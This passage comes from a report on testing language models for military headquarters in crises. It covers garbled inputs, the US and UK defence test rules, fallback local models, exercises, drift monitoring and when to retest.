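The drone case is the closest to a crisis test, because the operators mostly dictate their messages and software transcribes them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend testing the drones on abbreviations, unfamiliar jargon, likely misspellings and extra spaces. They also want testers to check that the model rejects dangerous commands and asks for clarification when a command is ambiguous. The survey reports no results from such tests, so although it helps with planning them, it can't be used to predict how a model will perform.

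Testing with matched pairs requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so even a buyer with no access to its internals can measure an accuracy drop or a false-answer rate. With partial access, the buyer can also search the fine-tuning data for leaked test items. With full access, the buyer can search all the training data and study the model's internal signals of uncertainty. The greatest weakness of the black-box case is that the buyer tests only once, and the result may no longer apply after the supplier's next update. The contract should give the buyer the right to retest the model and to be told when it changes.

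### US and UK test rules

#### United States

The main US manual on testing AI, DoD Manual 5000.101, explicitly excludes generative AI, which includes language models. It took effect in December 2024 and focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a system on labelled examples. The DoD promises to update it when test methods for generative AI mature. No such update appears to have come out, but a buyer should check.

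The manual describes much of what a crisis test needs for the systems it covers. Testers keep an independent test set that developers never see and shares no items with the training data. The set must represent real operations, include unfamiliar examples and "allow for the potential for spurious or erroneous inputs". But the manual does not mention radio transcripts, OCR errors, new code names or conflicting reports.

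Some testing rules do apply to language models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the general instruction above the manual, covers operational testing of the systems the department acquires, so it probably applies to a language model inside one of them. Army guidance on generative AI also tells developers to test software in controlled environments, according to Executive Gov (2024). The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice on how to test, but the requirements come from instructions and manuals, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

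The most important change in 2026 is the Department of War's goal of deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Its new AI strategy makes this a primary criterion for future purchases and calls for a "wartime approach" to removing "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Jamison's *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (2026) describes a new test manual from March, but it covers cyber testing, which is a different subject.

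#### United Kingdom

JSP 936 covers language models. Its examples include a language model in a personnel system and AI that supports planning. It exempts common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot if the material they produce carries little risk, but that exemption would be hard to claim for a tool that reads patrol reports in a crisis.

The directive defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and respond appropriately. Teams must define and demonstrate the right response to any such inputs they can reasonably expect. They must also test the system across its operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in, including realistic edge cases. The directive names none of the crisis conditions. The nearest phrase is "sparse or missing data", which it treats as a possible cause of failure.

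How a team defines the operational design domain therefore affects what it has to show. If the domain is "typed reports in digital form", a garbled radio message falls outside it, and the team only has to show that the system responds safely, perhaps by abstaining. If the domain includes messages with up to one word in four missing, the team has to show that the system meets its performance targets on them. Copying the test plan's conditions and severity levels into the definition would give testers specific requirements to check instead of a general duty.

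The directive's cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. In 2026 the Defence AI Centre added a practitioner's handbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, the handbook treats assurance as a repeating cycle and recommends system cards, which record the risks and environment of the whole system, not just the model. JSP 936 remains the main framework, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Its next two-yearly review is due by November 2026, so the requirements may soon change.

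### The system that will run when links fail

Approval should apply to a complete configuration, including the model version, compression, instructions, search index, glossary, OCR and speech software, and hardware. In a crisis, a headquarters that loses its network may switch to a smaller model on a local computer. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse any difference between the test and operational systems, including in computing hardware. DoD Manual 5000.101 tells testers to consider the effects of compressing a model, though it doesn't cover language models.

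The small model needs its own test because it will probably receive worse inputs than the large one. The jamming or damage that cuts the network also garbles messages, so an average over the routine mix of messages would overstate the small model's accuracy. WARBENCH's results for compressed models suggest that the tester should use the exact version that will be on the device.

The local computer also needs its own copies of the glossary and document store, which stop updating when the link fails. If engineers introduce AMBER an hour later, the local glossary won't have it, so the test should include a run with a glossary that is a day or a week old.

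The headquarters may end up approving fewer tasks for the local model. If the model passes on summaries but fails on conflicting reports, the software should switch off the function for handling conflicting reports and show staff which model is answering. For tasks that no local model can do well enough, staff need to practise working by hand. JSP 936 says that training should include difficult cases that force people back to such older methods.

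A headquarters can also lose a model for reasons other than a link failure. techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, an opinion piece from a trade body, describes how the US military faced losing access to Anthropic's model in February 2026 without an adequate substitute. A headquarters that has tested a second model on the same items would at least know which tasks that model could take over.

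### Testing in exercises

A test on stored items measures the model's answers but not how staff use them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, points out that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. An officer may notice most of a model's mistakes, or may trust a fluent summary and stop reading the reports.

In an exercise, two similar staffs can work through the same events, one with the model and one without. The umpires know what happened, so they can count the false facts that reach each commander and measure how long they take to arrive. They should cut the network without warning partway through, to test the switch to the local model and the staff's ability to work without it. They can also plant a few errors in the model's answers and record who notices.

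Two staffs are too few to measure a small difference, and a headquarters usually can't repeat a large exercise. Exercises are better for finding problems that tests on the stored items didn't reveal, such as a summary that arrives after the decision. Their records also help fill in the frequency column of the test plan.

### Monitoring live inputs

Once the model is in service, its inputs have no answer key, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed. Software can still track changes in the inputs by counting capitalised terms missing from the glossary, unreadable characters, cut-off messages and low-confidence scans. A MAUVE comparison of the inputs with the test items can reveal broader changes.

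Suppose a headquarters receives 500 messages a day, and 2 per cent normally contain an unexplained code name. The daily average is 10, with a standard deviation of about 3 if the messages are unrelated. An alarm set at 20 such messages a day would seldom sound by chance. But one new operation can produce many related messages, so a threshold based on past traffic is better. The check should also run at least daily, because a monthly report could arrive after the crisis is over.

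The response to an alarm depends on what the tester has already measured. If one word in ten is missing, and the model passed with one in four missing, staff can keep using the model. If half the words are missing and the model hasn't been tested at that level, the headquarters should return to manual work until someone tests it. For the systems it covers, DoD Manual 5000.101 calls for testers to support timely detection of drift and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

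Input drift is only a warning sign. Unfamiliar messages may be easy to read, and accuracy can fall on messages that look normal, such as scans with misread digits. Staff should also check a random sample of answers against the original reports each week, and more often during a crisis.

### When to test again

JSP 936 requires teams to test both old and new behaviour after an update, since a model that learns something new may get worse at something it used to do well. The Virginia Tech survey similarly recommends comparing accuracy on old and new data sources after each retraining. A headquarters can agree on its triggers in advance:

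| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version, instructions or compression | All conditions for every approved task |
| OCR or speech software | Scanned or radio items, starting from the original image or recording |
| Hardware or operating system | Clean items and a sample of each condition, then more if answers change |
| Live inputs beyond the tested severity | New variants at that severity, with new answer keys |
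| A serious false answer in service | New items resembling the one that failed |

Suppliers can change a hosted model without notice. Running a small fixed set of questions every day can reveal a change if answers start to flip more often than they did in repeated runs of the same version. The supplier may keep those questions in its logs, so the headquarters should never use them in the main test.

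The 30-day target for new models leaves little time for all this. If a full test takes two months, the model may have changed before the results arrive. The slowest part is preparing the damaged reports and their answer keys, but these don't depend on the model, so the headquarters can reuse them as long as they stay secret. A retest then consists of running the new version, marking its answers and checking a fresh sample of the judge model's marks, which could take days rather than months.

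The old version should stay available until the new one passes. If the new version is better at summaries but worse at handling conflicting reports, the headquarters can use each version for the task it passed.
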